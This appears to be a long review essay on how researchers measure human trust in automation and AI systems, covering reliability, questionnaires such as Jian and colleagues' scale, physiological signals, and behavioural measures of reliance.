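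The students trusted the more accurate detector more, as Lee and See's model predicts. But that detector was better on all five figures. For example, 78 per cent of its alarms were right, compared with 54 per cent for the other. The experiment therefore cannot show which figure the students' trust depended on. A researcher could find out by changing only the base rate, as in the factory.

Outside the laboratory, these figures are also only estimates. If an aid is right about 180 of 200 test items, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 93 per cent. The long-run share of correct alarms, estimated from 18 correct out of 36, could plausibly be anywhere from roughly a third to two-thirds.

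### Faults and error rates

Two machines with the same accuracy can have very different patterns of failure. One pump controller might fail on 20 of 200 runs, scattered at random, while another works for 180 runs, breaks, and fails on the last 20. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the first has a constant error rate and the second has developed a fault.

Researchers usually study error rates by comparing average trust across whole sessions, and faults by following trust from trial to trial. In an early experiment by Lee and Moray, trust in a faulty system reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the fault continued. A session average would have hidden both the delay and the recovery.

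Operators should trust the two pump controllers equally if trust follows average performance, but should have very little trust in the broken one if it follows recent performance. Both predictions also need to allow for failures counting more than successes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-diagnosis aid before it failed, and whether that failure was the first or second they had experienced. They found that failures affected trust more strongly than correct recommendations did.

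How much an error reduces trust also depends on its consequences. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognise a target image, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, and rated their trust. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the final outcome was bad, and a correct one increased trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. Two people who see the same errors can therefore end up with different levels of trust if only one of them catches the errors. To predict their trust, a researcher would need to record what each error led to as well as how many there were.

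### What people think the reliability is

People respond to what they have seen of a machine, which may not match its true reliability. Someone who watches ten decisions by an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the number of errors in each block of trials. Hutchinson and colleagues did so in three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. In one experiment, the aid was right about nine of every ten ships at first. Without warning, this fell to three, five or seven of every ten for the next 40 ships, depending on the group, and then returned to nine.

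In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these experiments. On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent result also strongly affected their estimates, so an estimate made just after an error could be much lower than one made just before it, although the true reliability was the same. More generally, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, possibly because they expect it to be perfect.

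If trust follows perceived reliability, it should fall some time after the machine gets worse. A researcher who measures trust too soon could conclude that it doesn't respond to reliability at all. But the model's defenders can also explain any mismatch between trust and true reliability by saying that people misjudged the machine. To rule that out, the researcher has to measure how reliable people thought the machine was.

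Strickland and colleagues consider judgements of reliability a particularly important part of trust, so people who rate an aid as accurate and also say that they trust it may be giving the same opinion twice. Hutchinson and colleagues improve on a rating of accuracy in one respect by asking for a probability, which researchers can compare with the aid's true reliability.

### When reliability changed and trust did not

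Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, also changed an aid's reliability while people were using it, but asked them how much they trusted it. They recruited 80 people online to judge whether images contained more orange or blue pixels, which was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer, the participant agreed or disagreed, and the screen showed the correct answer.

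Each participant completed six blocks of 50 trials. For one group, the assistant's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, and for the other it fell from 100 to 50. Every ten trials, participants moved a slider to show how much they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated system".

Holland and Neyedli predicted that trust would rise and fall with reliability. But reliability could mean either the assistant's performance in the current block or its average performance so far, and the two measures lead to different predictions.

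| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising group, current reliability (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Falling group, current reliability (%) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Rising group, average so far (%) | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Falling group, average so far (%) | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 |

If trust follows current reliability, the rising group should overtake the falling group after the third block. If it follows the average so far, the falling group should trust the assistant more until the last block, with the gap steadily closing. Neither happened. The falling group reported more trust throughout, and trust did not change significantly over the blocks in either group. (One sentence in the paper's discussion says that trust decreased in both groups, which contradicts its own results. That did happen in an earlier experiment by Rittenberg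 and colleagues.)

Holland and Neyedli conclude that people's trust depended on the assistant's initial reliability. This fits the data, but their statistical test appears to treat each person's six blocks as if they came from six different people, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. A similar experiment, in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), also found that trust was flat, but it was the same whether people had started with a perfect aid or one no better than chance. That experiment used the same six levels of reliability, but participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice and never learned whether they were right. Without feedback, they may not have been able to tell the two aids apart.

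In the 2025 experiment, participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's reliability, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign that people were relying on it. They probably were, but they may not have noticed that its reliability changed. Someone who followed the assistant on half the trials, regardless of its reliability, and was right on 60 per cent of the others would score 55 per cent in the block where it was least reliable and 80 per cent in the block where it was most reliable.

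The flat ratings contradict the prediction that trust follows current reliability, at least for this task and this slider. Participants may not have noticed that the assistant's reliability was changing, or they may have noticed without changing their trust. Holland and Neyedli could have told these explanations apart by also asking participants for the probability that the next recommendation would be right.

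### Easy errors and hard errors

Errors on easy tasks seem to hurt people's view of a system more than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people judged a predictive model less accurate if its mistakes came on tasks labelled easy than if they came on tasks labelled difficult or impossible. The 2026 paper also preregistered the hypothesis that errors on easy tasks would reduce use of an AI at least as much as two additional errors would. Because this hypothesis specifies a minimum size for the effect, it is much easier to contradict than a claim that difficulty matters.

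Users are also more likely to notice errors on easy tasks than on hard ones. A bookkeeper will see that a program has added two prices wrongly, but she may not see that it has misapplied an obscure tax rule. If the program makes both mistakes, she may experience only one.

For current AI models, a researcher has to specify whom a task is easy for. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. People may therefore trust these models less than their overall accuracy would suggest, because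 so many of the errors are easy for anyone to spot.

*Humanity's First Exam* also separates two meanings of reliability, which *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, calls competent decision making and repeated consistent functioning. For the exam, Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each task and ran each version six times. They used these runs to calculate how often a single answer was right and how likely a model was to get all of 16 answers right, four for each version.

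| Model | Single answer right (%) | All 16 answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart in single-answer accuracy but more than 29 points apart in consistency. People should trust them almost equally if trust follows single-answer accuracy, but should trust GPT-6.2 Astra much more if it follows consistency. Someone who asks an occasional question might never notice the difference in consistency, while someone who has a model process similar forms all day probably would.

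Accuracy alone doesn't determine consistency. If Claude Opus 5.5's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right about 23 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 63 per cent because its errors cluster on particular questions. One user may therefore see almost no errors while another, with slightly different questions, sees the same error repeatedly.

The same model's reliability can also change with its settings. When Kelly and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Astra with less reasoning effort, its single-answer accuracy fell by three points, to 94.9 per cent, but its consistency fell by 18 points, to 74.3 per cent. They also had to decide how to score refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would have made its consistency 67.4 per cent.

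These percentages don't measure how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. To test whether trust follows a model's reliability, an experimenter has to measure that reliability on the tasks her participants will do, with the same settings.

### Calibration needs something to compare trust with

Calibration is a match between trust and capability, so researchers can't assess it by measuring trust alone. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, who each rated an AI system they chose. The survey asked users whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it, but it did not record the kind of system or measure how well it performed.

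People who trusted their system more also considered their trust better calibrated, and those who considered it better calibrated reported relying on the system more. Both associations were strong, with standardised coefficients of about 0.6. (One of the calibration items was "I rely on the system appropriately", which may have inflated the association with reliance.)

Two users could both say that they trust their system a great deal and that their trust is justified, even if one system is right 95 per cent of the time and the other, used for the same purpose, is right 60 per cent of the time. Their questionnaires would be identical, although the second user probably trusts her system too much. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. The survey is evidence only about how well calibrated people feel, and Rehman does not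 claim more.

*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) argues that assessing the balance between trust and capability reveals more about how people use automation than measuring it objectively does. One of its examples of poor calibration is a driver who distrusts an automated car that drives safely and obeys the law. But calling this poor calibration requires evidence of how safely the car drives. The article is more convincing when it points out that trust may be well calibrated in some situations and poorly in others. A driver might be right to trust a lane-keeping system on a dry motorway but wrong to trust it on a wet country road, so researchers need to measure its reliability separately in each.

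Even with a good measure of reliability, a researcher can't compare it directly with a trust rating, because the two are on different scales. She can avoid this by asking people for the probability that the system will be right, as Hutchinson and colleagues did. Someone who expects a system to be right 70 per cent of the time, when it is actually right 90 per cent of the time, underestimates its reliability by 20 percentage points. But this comparison only shows whether people's beliefs about reliability are accurate, and they may still trust the system too much or too little given those beliefs.

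Du and colleagues compare reliability with behaviour instead. They argue that when 97 per cent of a detector's silences are right, people should leave about 97 per cent of them unchecked. This doesn't follow, because people can't tell from the detector which silences are wrong. A person who checks three silences in every hundred at random will almost never find a missed threat. She would do better to check all of them or none, depending on how much effort a check takes and how bad it would be to miss a threat.

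## Measuring trust

Unlike a machine's answers, a trust rating can't be checked against a correct one. An experimenter has to choose a definition of trust, an instrument, when to ask, and how to analyze the ratings, and any of these choices can determine whether a model of trust passes or fails.

The twelve-statement questionnaire by Jian and colleagues illustrates most of the difficulties. Researchers use it more often than any other questionnaire to measure trust in automation, so many of the findings that models of trust have to explain depend on it.

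### Putting the definition into the experiment

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviews 83 papers on experiments in which people made decisions with the help of AI. Only 22 of them define trust, in 11 different ways. The most common definition is Lee and See's, used in ten papers.

A definition of trust should affect how an experimenter runs her study. Lee and See's definition includes vulnerability, so her participants need something to lose. It also treats trust as an attitude, so she has to measure what they think as well as what they do. Vereschak and colleagues found that experimenters often leave these elements out. In 12 studies, participants had nothing at stake. Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies had real stakes, such as money or a tedious wait after each mistake. Most used imaginary stakes, such as game points or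 injuries to virtual teammates, which may not make anyone feel vulnerable. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

Vereschak and colleagues would say that a study measures confidence, not trust, if its participants have nothing to lose. Suppose students sort photographs of birds with an AI aid and receive the same pay however well they do. If they give higher trust ratings to an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time than to one that is right 70 per cent of the time, the ratings may show only that they can tell which aid is more accurate.

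Vereschak and colleagues also hold that trust requires positive expectations, and that an experiment with an aid below about 60 to 70 per cent accuracy is more likely to study distrust. Experimenters who follow this advice and avoid less accurate aids may miss a drop in trust that matters for testing Lee and See's model. In some of the studies that Lee and See collected, trust fell quickly only below about that level. The advice also assumes that distrust is different from low trust, which Jian and colleagues' results seemed to rule out.

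### Twelve statements from 138 words

Jian and colleagues wanted a questionnaire based on what people mean by "trust", not on a researcher's theory. They built it in three studies, none of which involved using an automated system.

Jian and colleagues began by giving seven graduate students of English or linguistics 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires. The students marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust, and described in writing what trust and distrust meant to them. The researchers added words from these descriptions. They dropped words that most of the students considered irrelevant, as well as those, such as "assertion", that some students linked to trust and others to distrust. But they kept every word from earlier questionnaires, including "familiarity", which the students had rated as unrelated to trust. This left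 96 words.

Next, 120 other students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some students thought about trust in general, some about trust between people, and some about trust in automated systems. For automated systems, the words' average ratings for trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.95, close to perfect opposition. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension and that one scale could measure both.

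Finally, 30 people compared the 30 words with the strongest links to trust or distrust. Each person rated the similarity of all 435 pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky". Jian and colleagues used these ratings to sort the words into 12 groups and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "deception", "lie", "phony" and four similar words became "The system is deceptive".

People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements are negative, so researchers reverse those ratings before averaging all twelve.

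The expert review in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, criticises the last step, in which Jian and colleagues turned the words participants had rated into the questionnaire's statements. The reviewers found no explanation of how they did this, and could not tell whether the statements were ever tested. Some statements differ greatly from the words they replaced. For example, "The system is reliable" stands for a group of words that includes "honesty", "friendship" and "love".

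Körber's later questionnaire on trust in automation came with a test of validity, but according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), two of its items were added after the analysis, so the published checks do not cover them.

Jian and colleagues called their scale a proposal and described how to validate it. An experimenter should make a system worse and check whether people rely on it less and also give it lower ratings. This is sensible, but a researcher who accepts the scale because its ratings fall when a system gets worse cannot then use falling ratings as evidence that trust follows reliability. She can avoid most of this circularity by validating the scale in a pilot study, with a change whose effect on trust is undisputed, and then using it to test questions on which models disagree, such as whether trust follows recent or average performance.

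### Trust and distrust, one factor or two

The correlation of −0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares words, not people. A word with a strong positive link to trust tends to have a strong negative link to distrust. "Joy", for example, is closely related to happiness and opposed to sadness, yet a parent at a graduation can feel both happy and sad. Testing whether someone can trust and distrust the same system requires people's answers, which Jian and colleagues had not collected.

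Researchers have since examined such answers with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together from one person to the next. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* that Spain and colleagues (2008) and Perrig and colleagues (2023) both found two related factors, roughly trust and distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in the answers of 270 people. The seven positive statements formed one group and four of the negative ones formed the other. "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both.

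They then checked this pattern on another 270 people and found that the wariness statement fitted better with the distrust statements. But both models they compared had two factors, so this check could not show whether two factors fit better than one. By one measure of fit, even the better model missed the cut-off they cited for a good fit.

Despite the two factors, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire measures a single concept well enough, because its consistency is high. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to the statements in a questionnaire tend to agree, and found a value of 0.94. But alpha can be high even if a questionnaire measures two different things. Suppose that statements within the trust group and within the distrust group correlate at 0.7, while statements from different groups correlate at only 0.2. Alpha for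 all twelve statements would still be 0.90, even though the two groups are only weakly related.

The number of factors matters because people with very different attitudes can have similar averages. A nurse might be confident that a program reads scans well but suspicious of what its manufacturer does with the data. If she gives 6 to every positive statement and 6 to every negative one, her average is 4.3 after the negative scores are reversed. A colleague with no opinion who gives 4 to everything has an average of 4. If trust and distrust are separate, a researcher who reports only averages will miss the difference between the nurse and her colleague.

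The two factors may also come from the questionnaire's wording, since every statement about distrust is negative and every statement about trust is positive. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will rate both kinds highly, which can produce two factors even if trust and distrust are opposites. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A researcher could test it by adding statements that break the pattern, such as "I cannot depend on the system" and "It is wise to keep an eye on the system". The second factor is probably an artefact if the statements group by wording, but if they group by meaning, people probably do hold trust and distrust separately.

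### Ratings that run high

The questionnaire may also make people look more trusting than they are. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings.

A positive bias in a trust questionnaire matters more for some claims than for others. If the questionnaire adds half a point to everyone's score, an experimenter can still compare two groups who both answered it, because the half-point cancels out. But she can't take an average of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 as evidence that people trust a system more than they distrust it, because without the bias the average would be 4, the middle of the scale. A positive bias can also hide differences between good systems, because people who already give one system a 6 or 7 have little room to rate a better one higher.

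Researchers can change the questionnaire to remove the bias, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers how researchers use and alter this scale, warns that altering the components of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity. Vereschak and colleagues found 32 papers that used questionnaires with several questions. Of these, 19 modified the original questionnaire, often without saying how, and none of the modified versions had been validated. The 32 papers used 21 different questionnaires, so even studies that define trust the same way may have measured it differently.

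### What the 2025 validation tested

McGrath and colleagues carried out the most thorough validation of the scale so far. In January 2023, they asked 270 people in the United States to read a short story in which they had used a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an AI assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version of the phone story, the assistant had found the reader a good plan. In the other, the plan had poor reception and too little data, and the reader was stuck with it for six months. People then rated the system on the twelve statements.

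Readers of the good stories trusted the systems much more. For the medical app, the average was 4.66 after the good story and 2.66 after the bad one. The differences for the three systems were between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological study. This shows that the scale can detect an obvious difference in performance between systems that people have read about, but not that it can distinguish an aid that is right 85 per cent of the time from one that is right 90 per cent.

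With another 270 people, McGrath and colleagues varied the systems' integrity instead, and the scale again distinguished the good stories from the bad. But in at least one story, integrity is hard to separate from performance. The dishonest phone assistant put sponsored plans at the top of its list without saying so, and the reader ended up paying for a more expensive plan than she needed, which is also poor performance. A better test would compare an assistant that hid its sponsorship with one that disclosed it, and have both recommend the same plan.

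They also checked whether trust scores were related to other attitudes, as theories of trust suggest. They expected people who generally trust machines to trust these systems more. In the performance study, this was true after the good stories (correlations between 0.41 and 0.67) but not after the bad ones (correlations close to zero). They also expected people who generally trust other people to give higher ratings, but in the same study they found no significant relationship.

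McGrath and colleagues interpret the second result as a finding about trust, and suggest that trusting people may not carry over to trusting AI. They may be right. But they had predicted the relationship in order to test the scale, and if a failed prediction counts only against the theory, the scale could not have failed the test. They could have decided beforehand which relationships they were sure enough of to use as tests of the scale.

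The trust scores predicted what people said they would do. The readers' age, gender, education and general attitudes, and the version of the story they had read, explained between 32 and 64 per cent of the variation in their intentions to use the systems. Adding the trust scores raised this to between 70 and 88 per cent. But nobody used a system, and the intention questions were very similar to the trust questions. Someone who has just rated her confidence in an assistant at 6 out of 7 will probably also agree that she would follow its recommendation. McGrath and colleagues call for studies that measure what people do.

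### Three statements instead of twelve

Answering twelve statements takes too long if a researcher wants to measure trust several times in one session. McGrath and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller set that could stand in for the full scale, and chose the statements about confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. The statement about familiarity had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale, so the seven students who had called "familiarity" unrelated to trust may have been right. Its correlations were never above 0.39, while those for confidence and trust were all above 0.8.

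In October 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested the short form using the story about phone plans. They varied the assistant's performance in one study of 182 people and its integrity in another of 180. About half the people in each study completed the full scale, and the rest completed the short form.

| | Average after bad story | Average after good story | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
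| Performance, twelve statements | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance, three statements | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity, twelve statements | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity, three statements | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short form separated the stories at least as well as the full scale did. This is unsurprising, because the short form leaves out statements that the stories would hardly affect. For instance, both versions of the phone story say the reader has used the assistant once before, so she should be equally familiar with it in both.

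The short form is suited to tracking trust over time, but not to some tests of a model. It has no statements about distrust, so researchers cannot use it to test whether trust and distrust are separate. It also has none about integrity, so they cannot use it to tell whether people's trust rests on a system's performance or on what Lee and See call its process or purpose.

The short form is also a doubtful instrument for testing whether trust leads to an intention to rely on a system. McGrath and colleagues chose its statements partly for how well they predicted people's intentions, so the link between trust and intention is partly built into it. A statement that measured trust perfectly but had little to do with intentions would have scored badly on that criterion.

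A stricter test could vary perceived risk, which in Lee and See's diagram affects the intention to rely but does not affect trust directly. An experimenter could give everyone the same story about the phone assistant but tell half of them that the contract lasts a month and the other half that it lasts three years. If the ratings measure trust in Lee and See's sense, they should be about the same in both groups, while the intention to follow the assistant should be lower for the longer contract. If the ratings fell as much as the intentions did, the questionnaire would probably be measuring willingness to follow the assistant.

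### When to ask

In 22 of the 55 questionnaire studies that Vereschak and colleagues examined, participants rated their trust only after they had finished using the system. A single rating at the end is easy to collect, but it cannot show how trust changed. Someone whose trust rose steadily to 5 gets the same score as someone whose trust fell from 7 to 3 and then recovered to 5.

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, repeatedly asked people to rate their trust during a simulated automated drive and found that it increased. Only some drivers experienced a malfunction, so the ratings could also show how trust developed with and without one.

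Each extra question about trust interrupts the task and may change what it measures. A driver who has to rate her trust every two minutes may start to watch the car more closely because she knows another question is coming. Researchers can check for this by having a second group answer only at the end. If its final ratings match those of the drivers who answered throughout, the repeated questions probably had little effect.

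The timing of the questions also has to be independent of the machine's errors. Suppose an aid makes one error in every ten trials and the experimenter asks about trust after every tenth trial. Every rating will follow an error if the error always comes on the tenth trial, but nine correct answers if it always comes on the first. The most recent result had a strong effect on estimates of reliability in Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, so the two schedules could give quite different levels of trust in the same aid. The experimenter can avoid this by randomizing the position of the error.

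### What arithmetic the answers allow

Researchers usually average trust ratings, which assumes that the steps between points on the scale are equal. Whether this holds depends on the level of measurement. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Temperatures in degrees Celsius are on an interval scale, where the step from 10 to 15 is as large as the step from 20 to 25. In *The Level of Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2020), Wei, Bolton and Humphrey investigated which level applies to trust, because the level determines which calculations, and therefore which statistics, are meaningful.

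Suppose two drivers rate their trust in car A at 2 and 6, and two others rate car B at 3 and 4. Car A has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if the ratings are only ordinal, the numbers show only their order, so the researcher could equally well have labelled the points 2, 3, 4 and 6 as 1, 4, 5 and 6. Car B would then have the higher average, 4.5 against 3.5, even though the drivers' trust had not changed.

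The new labels would fit drivers for whom the step from 2 to 3 is large, perhaps from refusing to use the car to giving it a chance, and the steps above it are small. Nobody knows whether people use a seven-point trust scale this way.

Some comparisons hold under any labels that keep the ratings in order. If, at every point on the scale, a larger share of one group gives ratings above that point, that group will always have the higher average. The two cars' ratings don't meet this condition, because both of car B's drivers gave ratings above 2, compared with one of car A's, but only car A has a rating above 4. The ratings of McGrath and colleagues' good and bad stories probably do meet it, because their averages were so far apart.

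Claims about the size of a change depend more on how the scale is labeled, and models of trust contain many such claims. One is that failures reduce trust more than successes raise it. Suppose a failure takes one driver from 6 to 4 and a success takes another from 2 to 3. The failure seems to have had twice the effect of the success. With the new labels, the same failure takes the first driver from 6 to 5 and the same success takes the second from 1 to 4, so the success seems to have had three times the effect of the failure.

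An experimenter can avoid this problem by having the same driver experience a failure and then a success, and checking whether the driver's trust returns to where it started. If it goes from 5 to 3 and back up to 4, it has ended lower than it began, and this remains true under any relabelling of the scale that keeps the ratings in the same order. But the result depends on which event comes first, so the experimenter would need another group to experience the success first.

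### Asking a single question

Vereschak and colleagues found 24 papers that measured trust with a single question. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Its 63 participants spent about 15 minutes with an AI system that helps researchers review scientific literature, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the system's summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Nineteen participants chose 1 or 2, another 22 chose 3, and the other 22 chose 4 or 5.

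These counts stay the same however one labels the points. For their comparisons, Islam and colleagues used tests that depend only on the order of the ratings. People who trusted the system more tended to expect it to save them more time (rank correlation 0.30). They found no significant difference in trust between researchers and others, but calculated that with so few people they could have reliably detected only a large one.

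A measure that uses a single question depends entirely on how that question is worded. The system already required people to check its work at several points, so "additional" checking could mean any checking at all or only checking beyond those required steps. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read it the second way. Someone who chose 5 may have meant that she would accept a report without reading it, or that she would check it when the system required it and not again. With several questions, a researcher can at least see whether the answers to one don't fit with the rest.

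Asking several questions has little advantage over asking one if the questions are nearly identical. The three statements in McGrath and colleagues' short form had an internal consistency of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them. People gave almost the same answer three times, so a single question, which McGrath and colleagues plan to test, might have done nearly as well.

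Single questions also make it practical to ask about particular functions. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had 24 people watch a simulated machine-learning program identify the letters S and H. In some blocks of trials, the program was better at one letter than the other. After each block, people rated their trust in its ability to identify S, H and all targets, from 1 to 5. When the program was right 60 per cent of the time overall but twice as accurate for one letter as for the other, people trusted it more to identify the letter it was better at. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for this attachment of trust to a particular function. When the program was right 90 per cent of the time, people's ratings for the two letters did not differ significantly. With the twelve statements, each person would have had to give 36 answers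 after every block instead of three.

### Signals from the body

Every questionnaire depends on people being able and willing to report their trust. Researchers can record physiological measures, such as heart rate, sweating and brain activity, continuously without relying on these reports or stopping the task, but it is hard to know what they measure.

Heart rate and sweating respond to stress, and some researchers reason that people who distrust a machine will be more stressed. But a driver's heart may also beat faster because the traffic is heavy or she is late. Vereschak and colleagues found no study in their collection that established a relationship between trust and either signal. Stites and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-driving golf cart in which heart rate, behaviour and people's own reports of trust largely did not agree.

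Brain activity is a more specific measure because researchers can tie it to a particular moment. De Visser and colleagues found that people who reported more trust in a program showed a larger brain response about a quarter of a second after its errors. Stites and colleagues later looked for the same pattern. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people watched a program identify letters, and compared the responses to its errors and its correct answers.

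They measured three parts of the response in four blocks of trials and calculated the correlation of each with people's trust ratings. Only one of the 12 correlations was significant, at −0.49. It involved a later part of the response, which de Visser and colleagues had not reported, and went in the opposite direction, with smaller responses in people who reported more trust. The reported probability of finding such a correlation by chance is 0.032, but this seems to be corrected for only two tests. Correcting for all 12 would raise it to about 0.19, which is not significant.

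The same late part of the brain response was larger when the 90 per cent reliable program made an error than when the 60 per cent reliable one did. People also gave the more reliable program higher trust ratings, but the larger response may reflect surprise rather than trust. The brain responds in a similar way to many kinds of rare events, and the more reliable program made only 16 errors in 160 trials, while the other made 64. Somebody who didn't care whether to trust the program could therefore have shown the same difference.

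To separate trust from surprise, an experimenter could keep the number of errors the same and change something else that should affect trust, such as how much an error harms the viewer's team. Even then, she would need another measure to show that trust had changed, because the brain response alone doesn't show what caused it. If she accepts the brain response as a measure of trust because it agrees with questionnaire ratings, it will share the ratings' problems and can't be used to show that they are wrong.

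The best a researcher can do is combine measures that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Stites and colleagues describe a study of automated parking by de Visser and colleagues, in which people spent more time watching the system they said they trusted less. Politeness might distort what drivers say about a parking system, but it is unlikely to affect where they look while the system parks the car.

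## Measuring reliance without assuming it shows trust

Researchers often record what people do with a machine, because behaviour doesn't depend on how people interpret a question. They may log whether a driver switches her car's automation on, how often she takes the wheel back, or how long she watches the road. These all measure reliance, but they can give conflicting results, and people can rely on a machine for reasons unrelated to trust.

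### What each measure counts

The simplest measure is whether people use the automation, or how much of the time they use it. It suits machines that people can switch on and off, such as the dairy's pump controller. But an operator who leaves the controller on all shift and checks the flow every minute gets the same score as one who leaves it on all shift and reads a newspaper.

Researchers can also measure reliance by counting interventions, the times a person takes over from the machine. Suppose one driver takes the wheel early in the trip and keeps it, while another takes it five times for two seconds each. The first driver intervened less often, so by this count she relied on the automation more, although she hardly used it.

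A common measure of reliance on systems that give advice is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. But two good judges of the same task will often agree without influencing each other. If an inspector answers 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an aid answers 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 78 per cent of the questions even if the inspector never looks at the aid.

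Many experimenters ask people for an answer before showing them the aid's advice, then let them change their answer. This separates the advice's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer. Holland and colleagues used it in a 2024 experiment in which the aid got steadily better for one group and worse for the other, while trust ratings stayed flat. Switching tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. They conclude that people's dependence on a system can change independently of their trust in it.

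Switching can also rise because the disagreements change as an aid improves, even if nobody notices the improvement. Suppose people's first answers are right 75 per cent of the time. Because they are less sure of their wrong answers, they switch to the aid's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements when they are wrong and in 40 per cent when they are right. With an aid that is right half the time, they are wrong in only a quarter of the disagreements, so they switch in 45 per cent of them. With a perfect aid, they are wrong in every disagreement, so they switch in 60 per cent. That is a rise of 15 percentage points, roughly the size of the trends in the experiment.

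Asking people for a first answer can also change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may stick to their first answer, and that many decisions outside the laboratory don't involve a separate first answer.

Monitoring is the share of time a person spends looking at what the automation is doing. Researchers usually take more time watching the road as a sign that a driver relies less on the car. But in a spatial reasoning task, Cao and Huang, in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people who looked longer at the AI's suggestion agreed with it more. Eye tracking doesn't show whether someone is checking a suggestion or absorbing it. Gaze data can still help because, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RelEYEance*, the outcome of a task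 may not show whether people verified the AI's messages before acting on them.

Behavioural measures can give different results even within one experiment. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) found that drivers' trust ratings were strongly related to their monitoring but only weakly related to how fast they took over and how far they stayed from a collision. If the researchers had recorded only one of these, they could have reported either a strong link between trust and behaviour or a weak one, depending on which measure they chose.

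### Alarms and silences

For alarms, Meyer drew a further distinction between compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than elsewhere, is doing nothing special while the alarm is silent. The students who did no checking while the drone detector was silent were relying on it in this sense.

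A single figure for how often someone follows the aid can hide the difference between compliance and reliance. Suppose the factory aid flags 36 of 200 items. A cautious inspector opens all 36 flagged items and 36 of the others, while a careless one opens nothing. Both follow the aid on 164 items, or 82 per cent. But the cautious inspector complies with every alarm and relies on 78 per cent of the silences, while the careless one complies with no alarms and relies on every silence.

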